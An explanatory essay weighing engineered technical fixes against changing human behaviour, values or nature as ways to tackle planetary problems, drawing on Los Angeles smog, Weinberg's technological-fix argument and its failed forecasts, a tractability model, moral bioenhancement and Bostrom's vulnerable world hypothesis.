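# Engineering Progress or Changing Human Nature: Which Is the More Tractable Way to Solve Planetary-Scale Problems?

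## What is being compared, and what would make one route more tractable?

Climate change, epidemic disease and weapons of mass destruction threaten people in every country. Some proposals for dealing with them rely on inventions, such as a machine, a vaccine or an industrial process, that shrink the problem while people go on living much as before. Others rely on people changing what they do or what they care about. Laws, taxes and treaties sit in between, since they change people's incentives but leave their character alone. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about where the effort should go, and much of their disagreement concerns tractability, meaning how much of a problem a given increase in effort or money would solve.

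Car exhaust is a useful small case because governments have tried all three approaches on it. In the early 1950s a Californian researcher traced the smog over Los Angeles to traffic. The cheapest remedy is to ask people to drive less. Stuttgart did this from 2016 to 2020, using road signs, radio and television to ask motorists to leave the car at home whenever still winter air threatened to trap pollution over the city. In *Air Quality Alerts and Don't Drive Appeals*, Dangel and Goeschl (2025) used records from automatic traffic counters and found that the appeals cut car trips by less than 1% on average. Traffic fell by about 3% over the first three days of an alert, and then the effect wore off, even though the city had a Green mayor, plenty of trains and lower fares during alerts. The fare cuts took the policy slightly beyond persuasion, which covers information, appeals, feedback and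 nudges but not payment or compulsion.

A government can also order people to drive less. In January 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to cut driving in Los Angeles by 82% between May and October, mainly by rationing petrol. *Controlling Oxidants in Los Angeles* (Downing, 1975) explains that the agency did so because the law allowed no delay past 1977 in meeting the smog standard, a court had ordered it to produce a plan, and it estimated that no set of devices could meet the standard alone. Hardly anyone took the plan seriously. Public hearings suggested that residents might accept a cut of 20–30%, and Downing thought even that was probably too high, because the people who came to the hearings were keener on pollution control than their neighbours.

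Making cars cleaner did work. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in emissions from new cars by 1975. According to EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*, the first catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust before it leaves the car, arrived in 1975, and new cars first met the (by then amended) standards in 1981. According to *Cars, Smog, and EPA*, a post on the blog Legal Planet, most observers had thought the limit on nitrogen oxides nearly impossible to meet. The standards limited emissions per mile, not the number of miles driven. EPA's *Air Quality* summary reports that miles driven rose by 197% between 1970 and 2025, while total emissions of the six main air pollutants fell by 78%. That total includes power stations and factories, so cleaner cars explain only part of the fall. For cars alone, if miles driven triple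 and every car emits 90% less per mile, exhaust emissions still fall by 70%.

The converter is a technical fix, an invention that removes or shrinks a social problem without first requiring people to change their attitudes (the physicist Alvin Weinberg's phrase was "technological fix"). It is also the product of an institution, meaning an enforced set of rules such as a law, tax, market or treaty. The same statute led to both the petrol-rationing plan, which would have required millions of drivers to give something up, and the exhaust limit, which required a few manufacturers to build something.

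### Four meanings of "changing human nature"

People use "changing human nature" to mean changing at least four things: behaviour, norms, values and evolved dispositions. Behaviour changes when a commuter takes the train one day instead of driving. A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches, so a norm against driving into town exists once drivers expect their colleagues to disapprove. Values are what an individual cares about, such as the health of strangers. Evolved dispositions are lasting tendencies to feel, value or act in a certain way, such as impatience or a preference for one's own children, which most people share because of evolution. Only these dispositions are human nature in the strict sense, and culture can steer them but not easily remove them.

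Behaviour can change without values or dispositions changing, so evidence about one settles very little about the others. At Buxton in England, people kept swimming in a bright blue industrial lagoon about as alkaline as bleach, despite the warning signs. The authorities dyed the water black, and most visitors stayed away. *Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action* (Varella, Novaes and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a case of working with people's existing dispositions. The dye changed behaviour by exploiting people's dislike of getting into dark water, and it left both that dislike and their values unchanged.

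A campaign could also succeed completely at changing values and barely improve air quality. Varella and colleagues report that environmental beliefs, attitudes and intentions have very little influence on what people do. They also cite a comparison of 186 societies in which reverence for nature was widespread but had no significant association with ecological outcomes.

Norms create a different difficulty in interpreting trials. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* (Jagers, Harring and colleagues, 2019) surveys research which finds that the vast majority of people are conditional cooperators, meaning they will do their part if others do theirs. A trial that sends leaflets to a random sample of households barely changes what people expect of each other, so if the leaflets fail, that is weak evidence about what would happen if those expectations changed. Leaflet trials also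 provide no evidence about whether drugs or genetic selection could make people less impatient. And a fixed disposition can still allow behaviour to change. Varella and colleagues give the example of short-sightedness, which is caused by the anatomy of the eye but can be corrected with spectacles.

### Two errors about what people are like

That review mainly rejects two common assumptions in writing about the environment. The first is that people are conservationists by nature and that modern economies have spoiled them. This has some support, since at least 36% of the world's remaining preserved forest lies in Indigenous territories. But Piro hunters in the Peruvian Amazon choose their prey to maximise short-term return, even when the species is vulnerable to local extinction, and humans were helping to wipe out large mammals tens of thousands of years before industrialisation. Where traditional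 societies have done little damage, Varella and colleagues attribute this mostly to sparse populations, simple tools and the absence of markets. They accept that some societies may have developed real conservation rules after shortages.

The opposite assumption is that people are destructive by nature and that little can be done about it. The usual example is Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a pasture or a fishery each take a little more until they have ruined it. Hardin held that the problem had no purely technical solution and called for a great extension of morality, though his remedy relied heavily on coercion that the public agrees to, which is closer to law than to moral change. Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, showed that the ruin is not inevitable. Communities that share a resource have often kept it going by talking to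 each other, watching for cheats and penalising them, without having to become better people first.

Varella and colleagues trace both mistakes to the habit of treating something that depends on circumstances as a fixed trait. They use flight as an analogy. Someone 350 years ago could have correctly observed that the human body is not built to fly and wrongly concluded that nobody ever would. Someone who denied the anatomical facts would have crashed. Aircraft work because engineers designed them around a body that cannot fly.

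This conceptual argument seems right, but it shows only that evolved tendencies do not rule out success. Whether a particular intervention succeeds is an empirical question, and some of the review's suggestions, such as using disgust to put people off meat, are closer to hypotheses than results. The review is also one side of a dispute. Atkinson and Jacquet had argued in 2022 that describing human brains as unsuited to dealing with climate change encourages fatalism, and that the most tractable barriers are cultural, not biological. Varella and colleagues see that argument as an excuse to ignore human nature. The two sides seem to differ little on tractability, since neither proposes to alter the biology.

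### What makes a problem planetary

Smog over Los Angeles was a hard problem but a local one. The dirty air stayed in one basin, the people who breathed it were largely the people who produced it, and a single legislature could regulate every company selling cars in the country. The carbon dioxide from the same cars affects the whole planet.

A problem is planetary in scale when very many people or organisations contribute to it, its effects cross borders and generations, and no single authority can make the contributors stop. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Stephen Gardiner describes climate change similarly: causes and effects are dispersed, agency is fragmented, and institutions are inadequate, across both space and time. Jagers and colleagues use a slightly different list (number of actors, distance in space, distance in time, complexity) and treat scale as a continuum. Climate change scores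 high on all four. Ocean plastic has many contributors but comparatively short delays and a fairly simple mechanism. Nuclear weapons fit the definition less well, since only a handful of governments hold them, but they are included because their effects could cross borders and nobody has authority over those governments.

These features remove the conditions that make cooperation work in a village. Contributors are anonymous to each other, and each one's share of the harm is too small to notice. People not yet born cannot return a favour or punish a slight. Jagers and colleagues conclude that making people aware of the damage is seldom enough, and that even very strong environmental values and norms should not be expected to change behaviour much outside exceptional conditions. Somebody outside the group of contributors usually has to step in. They acknowledge that creating such a third party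 is itself a collective action problem, because everyone would like someone else to do the work. They propose a framework but do not test it, and the evidence behind it comes mostly from laboratory games and local case studies. Still, their analysis counts against relying on goodwill alone, and it means that the institutional route also gets harder as the problem gets bigger.

### A rough model

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has a way of making tractability precise. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that an extra dollar does into three factors: the scale of the problem, how neglected it is, and its "solvability", which is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Solvability is tractability under another name:

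tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources

Two routes to solving the same problem have the same scale, so scale drops out of the comparison. Neglectedness still matters because the routes can have very different budgets. Doubling the world's budget for energy research costs vastly more than doubling its budget for leaflets, so a route can solve more of the problem per doubling but less per dollar. The comparison also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow, well-chosen problems look better than broad ones, as malaria does beside "global health". Similarly, engineering looks better when the problem is "nitrogen oxides per mile" than when it is "cities that are pleasant to walk in".

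To compare two projects with the same budget, it helps to break the share solved into four parts:

share solved = chance of success × share of people reached × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

Public health uses a more elaborate relative of this, the RE-AIM framework, which treats a programme's impact as a function of reach, efficacy, adoption, implementation and maintenance. *Evaluation of a workplace intervention to promote commuter cycling* applies it to a scheme for getting employees to cycle to work. The figures below are made up, only to illustrate the simpler version. The last column gives the value at which the invention would only match the campaign if the invention's other inputs stayed the same.

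| | Persuasion campaign | Risky invention | Invention ties at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1 | 0.2 | 0.027 |
| Share of people reached | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.067 |
| Effect on each | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Share that lasts | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Share of problem solved | 1.2% | 9% | |

The invention has a four-in-five chance of failing, but its expected value is still seven and a half times that of the certain 1.2% reduction. 80,000 Hours also compares options by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. Its example compares handing out bednets, which reduces malaria gradually, with inventing a vaccine, which may achieve nothing or a great deal. A government that could not risk achieving nothing might reasonably prefer the certain 1.2%.

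The ranking does not look very sensitive to any single input in the table, but errors in several inputs multiply. Ordinary optimism about a new technology could double the estimates of the invention's chance of success, reach and effect. Halving all three would lower its score to 1.1%, just below the campaign's. The invention would also lose if it cost more than seven and a half times as much as the campaign, on the rough assumption that returns are proportional to spending. The campaign would match the invention if it changed each person's contribution by 15% instead of 2%. The order therefore depends mostly on whether persuasion changes contributions by a few per cent or by tens of per cent, which experiments can measure.

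The campaign's "1" for lasting effect is generous, given what happened in Stuttgart after the third day. A 1 may be more accurate for an invention. Jagers and colleagues expect that once the car market has switched to electric vehicles and the chargers are in place, it will probably not switch back, even if governments withdraw the policies that drove the change. In the model, laws mainly raise the other inputs. The Clean Air Act improved the odds that someone would perfect the converter, then brought its reach among new cars close to 1.

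Multiplying averages in this way also assumes that everyone reached contributes equally to the problem. If a campaign against driving mostly reaches people who already cycle, the 60% of the population it reaches may produce only 20% of the exhaust. The model fails completely for weapons, because persuading 99% of the people who could release a pathogen does not remove 99% of the danger.

It also leaves out delay. If the invention arrives 26 years into a 30-year period, while the campaign starts at once, the invention's 9% averages only 1.2% over the whole period, and its advantage is gone. Side effects can be good or bad. Lead damages catalytic converters, so their introduction brought in unleaded petrol, and lead in the air fell dramatically. Converters did nothing about carbon dioxide, for which the United States had no national car standards until 2010.

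The formula does not include fairness or consent, so a route can be more tractable even if the people affected would refuse it. Petrol rationing is hardest on people who have no bus service. Swimmers at Buxton could see that the water had turned black, but many nudges work best on people who do not notice them. For that reason, Varella and colleagues want such measures to be designed openly and accepted democratically.

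## Why expect invention to be easier than persuasion?

The best-known case for preferring inventions comes from a 1966 lecture by Alvin Weinberg, who had helped design the first nuclear reactors and directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he used "social engineering" for any attempt to make people behave better, usually by law but also by education, organisation or moral appeal. His term therefore covers both persuasion and institutions. Some of his favourite technical fixes also turned out to need a law.

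### Weinberg's argument

Weinberg starts from the idea that a social problem exists because many people each behave in a way that harms the rest. Solving it by persuasion requires changing very many minds, whereas a technical project needs only a few people to agree. Kennedy decided almost single-handedly to send men to the moon, and once Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, setting up the Manhattan Project was relatively simple.

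Those few decisions also don't usually have to be repeated. Every engineer on the Manhattan Project had to choose whether to work on a bomb, but nobody had to choose again before each experiment. Weinberg draws the same contrast between the pill, which a woman has to keep wanting to take every day, and the intrauterine device (IUD), which requires only one decision because it can stay in the womb for years after a doctor fits it.

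Engineers can also tell whether they have succeeded. A hydrogen bomb either explodes or it doesn't. Failures are clear too, though they can be expensive. The government spent about a billion dollars finding out that a nuclear-powered aircraft was too difficult to be worth building. Nobody can say with the same confidence when a city needs no more renewal or when its air is clean enough.

Finally, a technical fix works with human nature as it is, "with all its cupidity and crassness and indolence". Persuaders usually ask people to give up something now for a distant benefit. If people want more water, the technologist gets them more water. Weinberg also sees this as a matter of respect, since technologists ask what right an expert has to deny people green lawns and swimming pools if there is some alternative.

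These steps support less than they seem to, because the small number of decisions and the clear test of success concern only getting a device built. The other two points, about one-off decisions and about greed and laziness, do bear on whether millions of people will use it. The clear test also measures only whether the device works, not how it affects the social problem. Anyone can see that a hydrogen bomb has gone off, but it is at least as hard to judge whether hydrogen bombs prevent wars as whether a city needs renewing.

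The idea is older than Weinberg's phrase for it. In *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, the historian Sean Johnston (2018) traces it to Howard Scott, a self-styled engineer whose Technocracy movement wanted technical experts to run the government. Scott liked to tell a story about streetcar passengers who kept falling off the crowded outside platforms. Laws, policing and public education did little to stop the falls, so engineers built cars without platforms.

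In a companion study, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), Johnston follows the phrase through Weinberg's letters. In 1965 Weinberg asked a colleague whether a "cheap technological fix" might exist for every social problem, which would make social science obsolete. In June 1966 he wrote a fan letter to Ralph Nader, who was campaigning for safer cars on the grounds that redesigning a car is quicker than reforming its driver. Weinberg admitted that his lecture had begun partly tongue-in-cheek, but said the logic of Nader's approach had made him take it more seriously. He was much more tentative when addressing social scientists. Johnston argues that the looseness of the idea helped it survive criticism. A fix was sometimes a stopgap that allowed time for reform and sometimes a substitute for reform. The stopgap version is far easier to defend, since it only has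 to reduce the harm for a while.

### Fuller's version

Buckminster Fuller, the designer best known for the geodesic dome, had reached a similar conclusion about people. Dan Lockton, who studies how design affects behaviour, quotes Fuller telling the *New Yorker* in 1966 that he would never try to reform man, because "that's much too difficult", but would modify the environment to get man moving in "preferred directions".

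Fuller also thought people behave badly because they believe resources are scarce. In a letter in the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Fuller on Design Science*, he wrote that followers of every political ideology assume there will never be enough for everyone, so they prepare for a war over who goes without. But engineers keep getting more use out of each ounce of metal and unit of energy. Fuller concluded that the world could already support everyone at a higher standard of living than anyone had known, and that this made all political ideologies obsolete.

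If scarcity were the cause of conflict, invention would remove the motive for fighting instead of working around it. But a world that can produce enough for everyone may still not share it out. Weinberg thought mass production had made poverty a tractable problem in the West, but he accepted that distribution there was still inefficient and, by Marxist standards, unfair.

The phrase "preferred directions" also shows a difference between Weinberg and Fuller. Weinberg's technologist supplies the water people already want, while Fuller's designer decides where people should go and arranges their surroundings accordingly. Fuller's approach is closer to dyeing the lagoon at Buxton. ArtsJournal's *Buckminster Fuller Believed Technology Is Mankind's Salvation* includes the unkind but fair comment that Fuller wanted "design-led humans" instead of human-led design.

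### Lowering the price of doing right

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Artificial organs*, a 2012 post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, presents a more recent version of the argument. Its author was almost certainly the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong (the commenters address him as Stuart). He holds that technological solutions tend to beat institutional ones, which generally do much better than "good guy" solutions that rely on changing individuals' attitudes.

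Organ donation is his main example. The good-guy approach was to hope people would volunteer to donate their organs after death. Some countries improved on this by presuming consent, so that people had to opt out. Cheap artificial organs would be better still, because nobody would need a donor. The post gives no figures for the gain from presumed consent, and artificial organs were still only a hope when it was published. Artificial organs would also create new duties. As Hutchison and Sparrow point out in *What pacemakers can teach us about the ethics of maintaining artificial organs*, a patient with a mechanical heart would depend on doctors and manufacturers to keep it working for years.

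The best argument for the ranking is in the comments underneath. A reader called Dave, probably Dave Frame, who also wrote for the blog, borrows the economist Charles Kindleberger's phrase "cheap Samaritan" for someone who helps others when the benefit to them is large and the cost to himself is low. Most people, Dave thinks, never aspire to be any other kind. Technology changes relative prices, and sometimes it makes doing the right thing cheap enough for ordinary people to do it. (He thinks steam power did this for free labour, a claim that needs its own examination.)

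Suppose, to use invented figures, that a clean boiler costs £500 more than a dirty one, and that a typical buyer would pay up to £50 extra to spare strangers the smoke. Even an astonishingly successful campaign that doubled everyone's concern for strangers would raise that only to £100 and sell hardly any clean boilers. If an engineer cut the extra cost to £40, the typical buyer would choose the clean boiler without any change in values. If the engineer could cut it only to £80, the campaign would make the difference. So the argument favours invention most strongly when the right choice starts out very expensive, or when an invention can make it cheaper than the wrong one. In cases between these, invention and persuasion help each other.

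Dave adds that technology is politically easier. People buy an invention if they see a benefit in it, and they can bargain over how a law divides its burdens. Nobody has given moral campaigners a mandate, and Dave thinks people react badly to hectoring. He offers no data on this.

Another commenter, Elisa, objects that researchers started work on artificial organs because people cared about patients and persuaded institutions to pay for it. Dave agrees about organs but denies that this holds in general, citing James Watt, who improved the steam engine because it was interesting and might be useful. Both are right about their examples, but Elisa's objection weakens the ranking because it suggests that attitudes, institutions and inventions are often stages in one process. The Oxford post itself describes the catalytic converter this way, with the regulator creating the market for the device.

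### What became of Weinberg's forecasts

Weinberg's lecture includes several predictions specific enough to check. None of the three civilian ones came true on his timetable.

He considered the IUD the most important one. He reported that the Indian government was supplying five million devices a year and hoped to cut births from 20 million to 13 million a year. Officials did have such hopes. The Press' *Contraceptive for Indian Women* (1965) reported a plan to fit two million "loops" in 1966–67 and five million a year after that, and to lower the birth rate from 40 to 25 per 1,000 within ten years.

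The device prevented pregnancy in most women who kept it, but getting women to accept and keep it was harder. *Problems of Lippes Loop with Untraceable Thread* (Sen and Mitra, 1971) puts the number of Indian women fitted since 1965 at more than three million, which seems to be fewer than officials had meant to fit in a single year. Common complaints included heavy bleeding and vague abdominal pain. These complaints weaken Weinberg's point about one-off decisions, because a woman who bleeds heavily has a reason every month to stop using the device.

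The World Bank's *The Global Family Planning Revolution* describes how India's government raised its annual IUD targets from 2.33 million to an absurd 19.69 million by 1970–71. After the 1971 census showed that population growth was not slowing, officials turned to vasectomies, offering cash and goods to men who attended mass "camps". During the political emergency that began in 1975, the states resorted to coercion, and sterilisations reached 8.26 million in twelve months. According to *Sterilization regret in India*, most of the operations in that period were forced, and most were on men. The backlash helped bring down Indira Gandhi's government.

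The birth rate had fallen from 42 per 1,000 in 1960–61 to 35 in 1974–75, about half the proportional drop officials had promised. The population was growing by some 12 million a year and would have reached roughly 600 million by then, so a rate of 35 per 1,000 meant about 21 million births a year, slightly more than when Weinberg gave his lecture. Some of the fall in the rate also had little to do with contraceptives. In one much-praised pilot area, later analysis suggested that a rise in the age of marriage had mattered more than the family planning programme.

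Persuasion had an even worse record. In the early 1950s the health minister would accept only natural methods, so an American adviser devised a necklace of 28 coloured beads to help women keep track of their fertile days. Some of the necklaces ended up on cows' horns. The World Bank history attributes the failure partly to ignoring why families wanted children, especially sons. Those reasons remained when the loop was introduced.

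Weinberg was right about IUDs in some places. *The making of the 'useless and pathological' uterus in Taiwan* reports that they were the leading method there between 1964 and 1976, with 64% of the total. In India they never caught on. *Barriers and Acceptance of Intrauterine Contraceptive Devices (IUCD) Among Married Women* reports that use fell from 2.0% in 1992–93 to 1.5% in 2015–16, although government clinics provide them free. India's fertility eventually fell anyway, to about 2.2 children per woman. *Modern contraceptive use among women in need of family planning in India* finds that female sterilisation accounts for three-quarters of modern contraceptive use there, and attributes this largely to decades of government promotion. Like having an IUD fitted, sterilisation is a one-off decision, so Weinberg's reasoning on that point holds up better than his choice of device.

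Weinberg's forecast for water was more technical. Distilling a thousand gallons of fresh water from the sea takes at least 3 kilowatt-hours. If giant reactors could supply electricity at 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy would cost at least half a cent, and Los Angeles was already paying 20–25 cents for that much water. That left about 19 cents to build and run the plant. He expected a first plant near Los Angeles to produce 150 million gallons a day at 22 cents per thousand, and "huge" plants to follow on dry coasts around the world within ten to twenty years.

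Los Angeles never got its plant. Johnston records that the Soviet Union had run small nuclear desalting plants since 1964, and that Japan and India later built some, so the principle was sound. But the Johnson administration did not take up Weinberg's larger scheme for reactor complexes that would irrigate deserts and make fertiliser. Large desalination plants eventually spread along dry coasts, mostly using membranes and no reactors. Weinberg's scheme failed because the few people who had to agree to it refused, though he had thought getting their agreement would be easy. Public attitudes to saving water had little to do with the failure.

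The electric car took much longer than Weinberg expected. In 1966 he thought that a car with a range of 200 miles was "not so very far away" and would be cheaper to run than a petrol one. Cars with that range went on sale in about 2008, at a price few people could afford, and governments then used subsidies and emissions rules to help create a mass market. Weinberg had expected the electric car to clean the air without any law, and contrasted it with making people pay for "expensive gadgets that clean up the exhaust on their present cars". For some forty years, the air over Los Angeles instead improved with the help of a similar device, the catalytic converter, which drivers got because the law limited exhaust.

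Weinberg's boldest claim was that the hydrogen bomb gave leaders a selfish reason for peace, after religious leaders had urged people to love their neighbours for centuries without much success. He guessed that anyone who ordered a large-scale attack had perhaps a 50% chance of being killed as a result. The bomb worked as a device, and the superpowers did not fight each other directly. In 1993, after the Cold War had ended, Weinberg wrote that a technological fix had made this possible.

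That may be true, but the evidence is weak. We have no Cold War without hydrogen bombs for comparison, and we would also expect a few decades of peace from a fix that carried a small yearly risk of catastrophe. Weinberg's later views are also in tension with his claim. Johnston reports that by 1985 Weinberg thought future nuclear wars could be avoided only if the public came to regard Hiroshima as "a profoundly mystical event", which would be a large change in attitudes.

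We cannot estimate how often technical fixes succeed from four examples chosen by one enthusiast for nuclear power. In those examples, he was mostly right about what was physically possible but far too optimistic about timing, cost and acceptance.

### Missing, unwanted or misdirected fixes

The Oxford post identifies the main weakness of the technological route: "the tech just may not be there at all". A cheap machine for taking carbon dioxide out of the air would solve global warming, but no such machine exists yet. For poverty, its author cannot even imagine what the invention would look like, whereas Weinberg believed it already existed in the form of mass production. This disagreement between two defenders of technical fixes suggests that what counts as one is less clear than Weinberg made it sound.

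Someone must also want the invention enough to pay for it. Weinberg accepted that his desert complexes were too expensive and too slow to pay off for private investors. In 1968 he sent each of the main presidential candidates a briefing paper in which he called the complexes the "Apollo of the '70s". In his lecture, he treats the small number of decision-makers in a technical project as an advantage, but this is true only when they agree. If they don't, there is no one else to approach, whereas a campaign that fails in one town can continue in the next.

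People then have to use the invention. In *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2025) argues that the development and use of steam and nuclear power always depended on human choices, and therefore on values and power structures that could have been different. Weinberg's experience with nuclear power supports this argument. Late in life, he observed that it "seems to do best where the underlying political structure is elitist".

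Safer cars are a milder case. A. David Wunsch (2021), in a *Book Review* of Johnston's *Techno-Fixers*, notes that the American death rate per mile driven is now 7% of what it was in 1923, thanks to seat belts, air bags, better roads and the like. But legislators had to require many of these, and somebody had to persuade the public to accept them.

This objection is correct but easy to overstate, because some fixes leave the user almost nothing to decide. A passenger boarding Scott's improved streetcar found no platform to stand on, and a driver whose new car has a catalytic converter does not need to know it is there. An Indian mother considering the loop had to accept a stranger's advice about her family, a medical procedure and possibly months of bleeding. All three are cases of adoption, but the streetcar and the converter required a handful of companies to act, while the loop required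 millions of individuals to do so.

Weinberg's most embarrassing proposal misdescribed the problem. In August 1965 the police treatment of a Black motorist set off days of rioting in Watts, a mostly Black district of Los Angeles. Johnston recounts that two days after the rioting ended, Weinberg wrote to one of President Johnson's advisers to suggest air-conditioning the slums. Riots seemed to come in the hottest weather, someone had shown him a correlation between heat and rioting in India, and he thought discomfort was one of "the roots of the trouble". He estimated the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 homes, or about $270 each. In the published lecture he called the idea "fanciful", but he went on to lobby the government for air-conditioned public housing.

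Heat may well affect when a riot breaks out, but it does not explain why so many people in Watts were angry enough to riot. Weinberg wanted only to make riots less likely while "more profound social changes" took effect. But a government that no longer faces summer riots has less reason to make those changes.

Streetcar platforms were different because the injuries came directly from the platform, so removing it stops them, whatever passengers think about safety. In 1975 the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer argued against Weinberg, in a passage Johnston quotes, that safer cars and polio vaccine are sensible fixes because they fit values people already hold. They considered poverty much less tractable, because it involves people comparing themselves with others and expecting more as they get richer. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson later proposed rules for telling the two sorts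 of problem apart.

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess argued that a technical fix looks reasonable only because its designers have framed the problem narrowly, usually in a way that leaves existing interests alone. Johnston adds that communities may accept a fix without noticing that a company or government chose both the problem and the solution. These concerns are a good reason to ask the residents of Watts what the trouble was, but a weak argument against removing the platforms from streetcars.

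### Weinberg's concession

Weinberg anticipated many of these objections. In the version he published that December, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he accepted that technical fixes are "incomplete and metastable" and said that they tend to replace one social problem with another. In physics, something is metastable if it is stable when left alone but can collapse into a different state when disturbed. Weinberg also dropped the forecast about Indian births. In April he had said that the IUD made an impossible problem "soluble", but in December he said only that it made the problem "much less hopeless". He agreed with his critics that social engineering would eventually be necessary: "Technology will never replace social engineering." But he thought technology could give reformers more options and more time.

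His main example of metastability was the peace kept by the hydrogen bomb. It was fragile in the short term because whoever struck first had a large advantage, and in the long term because poor countries would not put up with their poverty forever. He suggested a further fix for each weakness: civil defence against a first strike, and $4 billion a year of nuclear desalination plants to feed more than ten million extra people annually. Neither happened on anything like the scale he had in mind.

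In a 1976 exchange with Burns and Studer, he answered critics who preferred social remedies by arguing that social fixes also have unforeseen side effects, and have gone wrong more often than technical ones because they address the root of the problem. He could have cited India, where forced sterilisations were then at their height. That coercive programme did serious harm to millions, whereas the loop that preceded it had mostly disappointed people.

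By the 1970s Weinberg was worried about reactor safety in his own field, nuclear energy, and he came to regret having done so little about nuclear waste at Oak Ridge. He proposed putting reactors in guarded "nuclear parks" far from cities, where a "nuclear priesthood" of specialists would look after them. Cheap nuclear energy was supposed to spare people from having to change how they lived, but he now thought society would need a body of unusually careful people to keep it safe.

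## Could more powerful technology make better people necessary?

Weinberg wanted unusually careful people to look after a few reactors. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that technology has made ordinary human character too dangerous, so people in general will have to become morally better if civilisation is to last. They think education may be too slow, so they also want research into moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic selection or other biological means to make people more morally motivated. If they are right, new technology cannot be a substitute for changing people, because each powerful invention makes that change more necessary.

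### From easy harm to moral bioenhancement

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, start from the claim that harming people is easier than benefiting them. It is easier to kill someone than to save a life, and easier to injure than to cure. Persson and Savulescu (2012), in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, add that most changes to a complicated working system will make it worse. Technology increases the power to benefit people, but they think it increases the power to harm them more. The turning point came in the middle of the last century, when nuclear weapons made it possible to end all worthwhile life on Earth. They are inclined to believe that, since then, people would have been better off without such technology, given how badly people handle it.

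This claim is about what one person or a small group could do. It does not mean that people do more harm than they used to, and Persson and Savulescu accept that the share of people who die violently has fallen greatly since prehistoric times. But the death toll depends on how many people each attack kills as well as on the number of attacks, so one attack that killed a billion people could outweigh a long decline in violence.

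They then turn to psychology. For most of human history, people lived in groups of at most about 150 and evolved to care about family and acquaintances, to put the near future first, and to feel guilty about harm they had caused themselves. People feel much less guilt about harm they failed to prevent, or to which they contributed along with millions of others. These tendencies did little damage when people's tools affected only a few acres, but they are a poor guide to dealing with emissions whose worst effects will fall on strangers at the end of the century.

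Democracies have the same problem, because politicians who propose painful measures for the sake of foreigners and the unborn tend to lose elections. Defenders of democracy sometimes cite the jury theorem, a result in probability. If 10,001 voters each have an independent 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each voter's chance is 49%, that falls to about 2%. Savulescu and Persson think that shared biases put voters below 50% on climate policy. The theorem can't show which side of 50% voters are on, so it adds little to the claim that they are biased. The Clean Air Act is a partial counterexample, since a democracy passed it despite the cost, but the smog was harming the voters themselves.

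Persson and Savulescu argue against relying on moral teaching alone, because after some 2,500 years of it, moral progress has been modest beside technical progress. An engineer inherits what earlier engineers worked out and can build it into a machine that a novice quickly learns to use. A person's moral competence mostly dies with them, so each generation has to be trained again. Persson and Savulescu even say that nobody can use moral competence to build devices that help later generations to be moral. That seems too strong, because a court or a pollution law is roughly such a device and keeps working after the people who fought for it have died.

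Savulescu and Persson's conclusion is more modest than their premises. They ask only that researchers investigate moral bioenhancement, which they accept is "practically impossible at present". They also accept that no drug yet has precise enough effects, and that education may have the largest part to play. Moral improvement could be necessary without being feasible, and they concede that there may be no realistic solution at all. The case for putting effort into it depends on how much it would reduce the danger. That differs greatly between weapons, where the danger comes from a few people who want to do harm, and climate change, where it comes from billions who mean no harm but do not care enough to stop.

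### A few people who want to destroy

Persson and Savulescu think a small number of "morally warped individuals" will always remain even if most people's morals improve, so they also call for extensive state surveillance, less privacy, and limits on publishing research that terrorists could use.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom considers it lucky that these materials are very hard to produce, which is partly why only nine states have nuclear weapons.

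He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. A programme of moral improvement that made 99% of them harmless would be far more successful than any in history, but it would still leave 80 people willing to use the weapon.

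Whether 80 is few enough depends on the weapon. If each of them destroyed a city of five million, up to 400 million people would die. That is below the 1.2 billion deaths (15% of humanity) that Bostrom uses as one threshold for the devastation of civilisation. If the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, one person would be enough to cross that threshold.

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk by only 5–10%. He reasons that we have little idea how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so we should treat each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Suppose the number needed is somewhere between 1 and 8,000, and is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. Cutting the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 then helps only if the number needed is more than 4,000:

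reduction in risk = log(8,000 ÷ 4,000) ÷ log(8,000) ≈ 8%

On the same assumption, reducing the number of the most dangerous people on Earth from 8,000 to 80 would cut the risk by about 51%. That would be a large benefit, but small relative to the effort of reforming 99% of them.

Bostrom finds changing preferences more promising when only a few people or governments can do harm. A nuclear standoff would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other the way Finland and Sweden do. As long as a dangerous biological technique still requires a specialised laboratory, employers can keep dangerous people away from the equipment by screening staff, without having to reform anyone.

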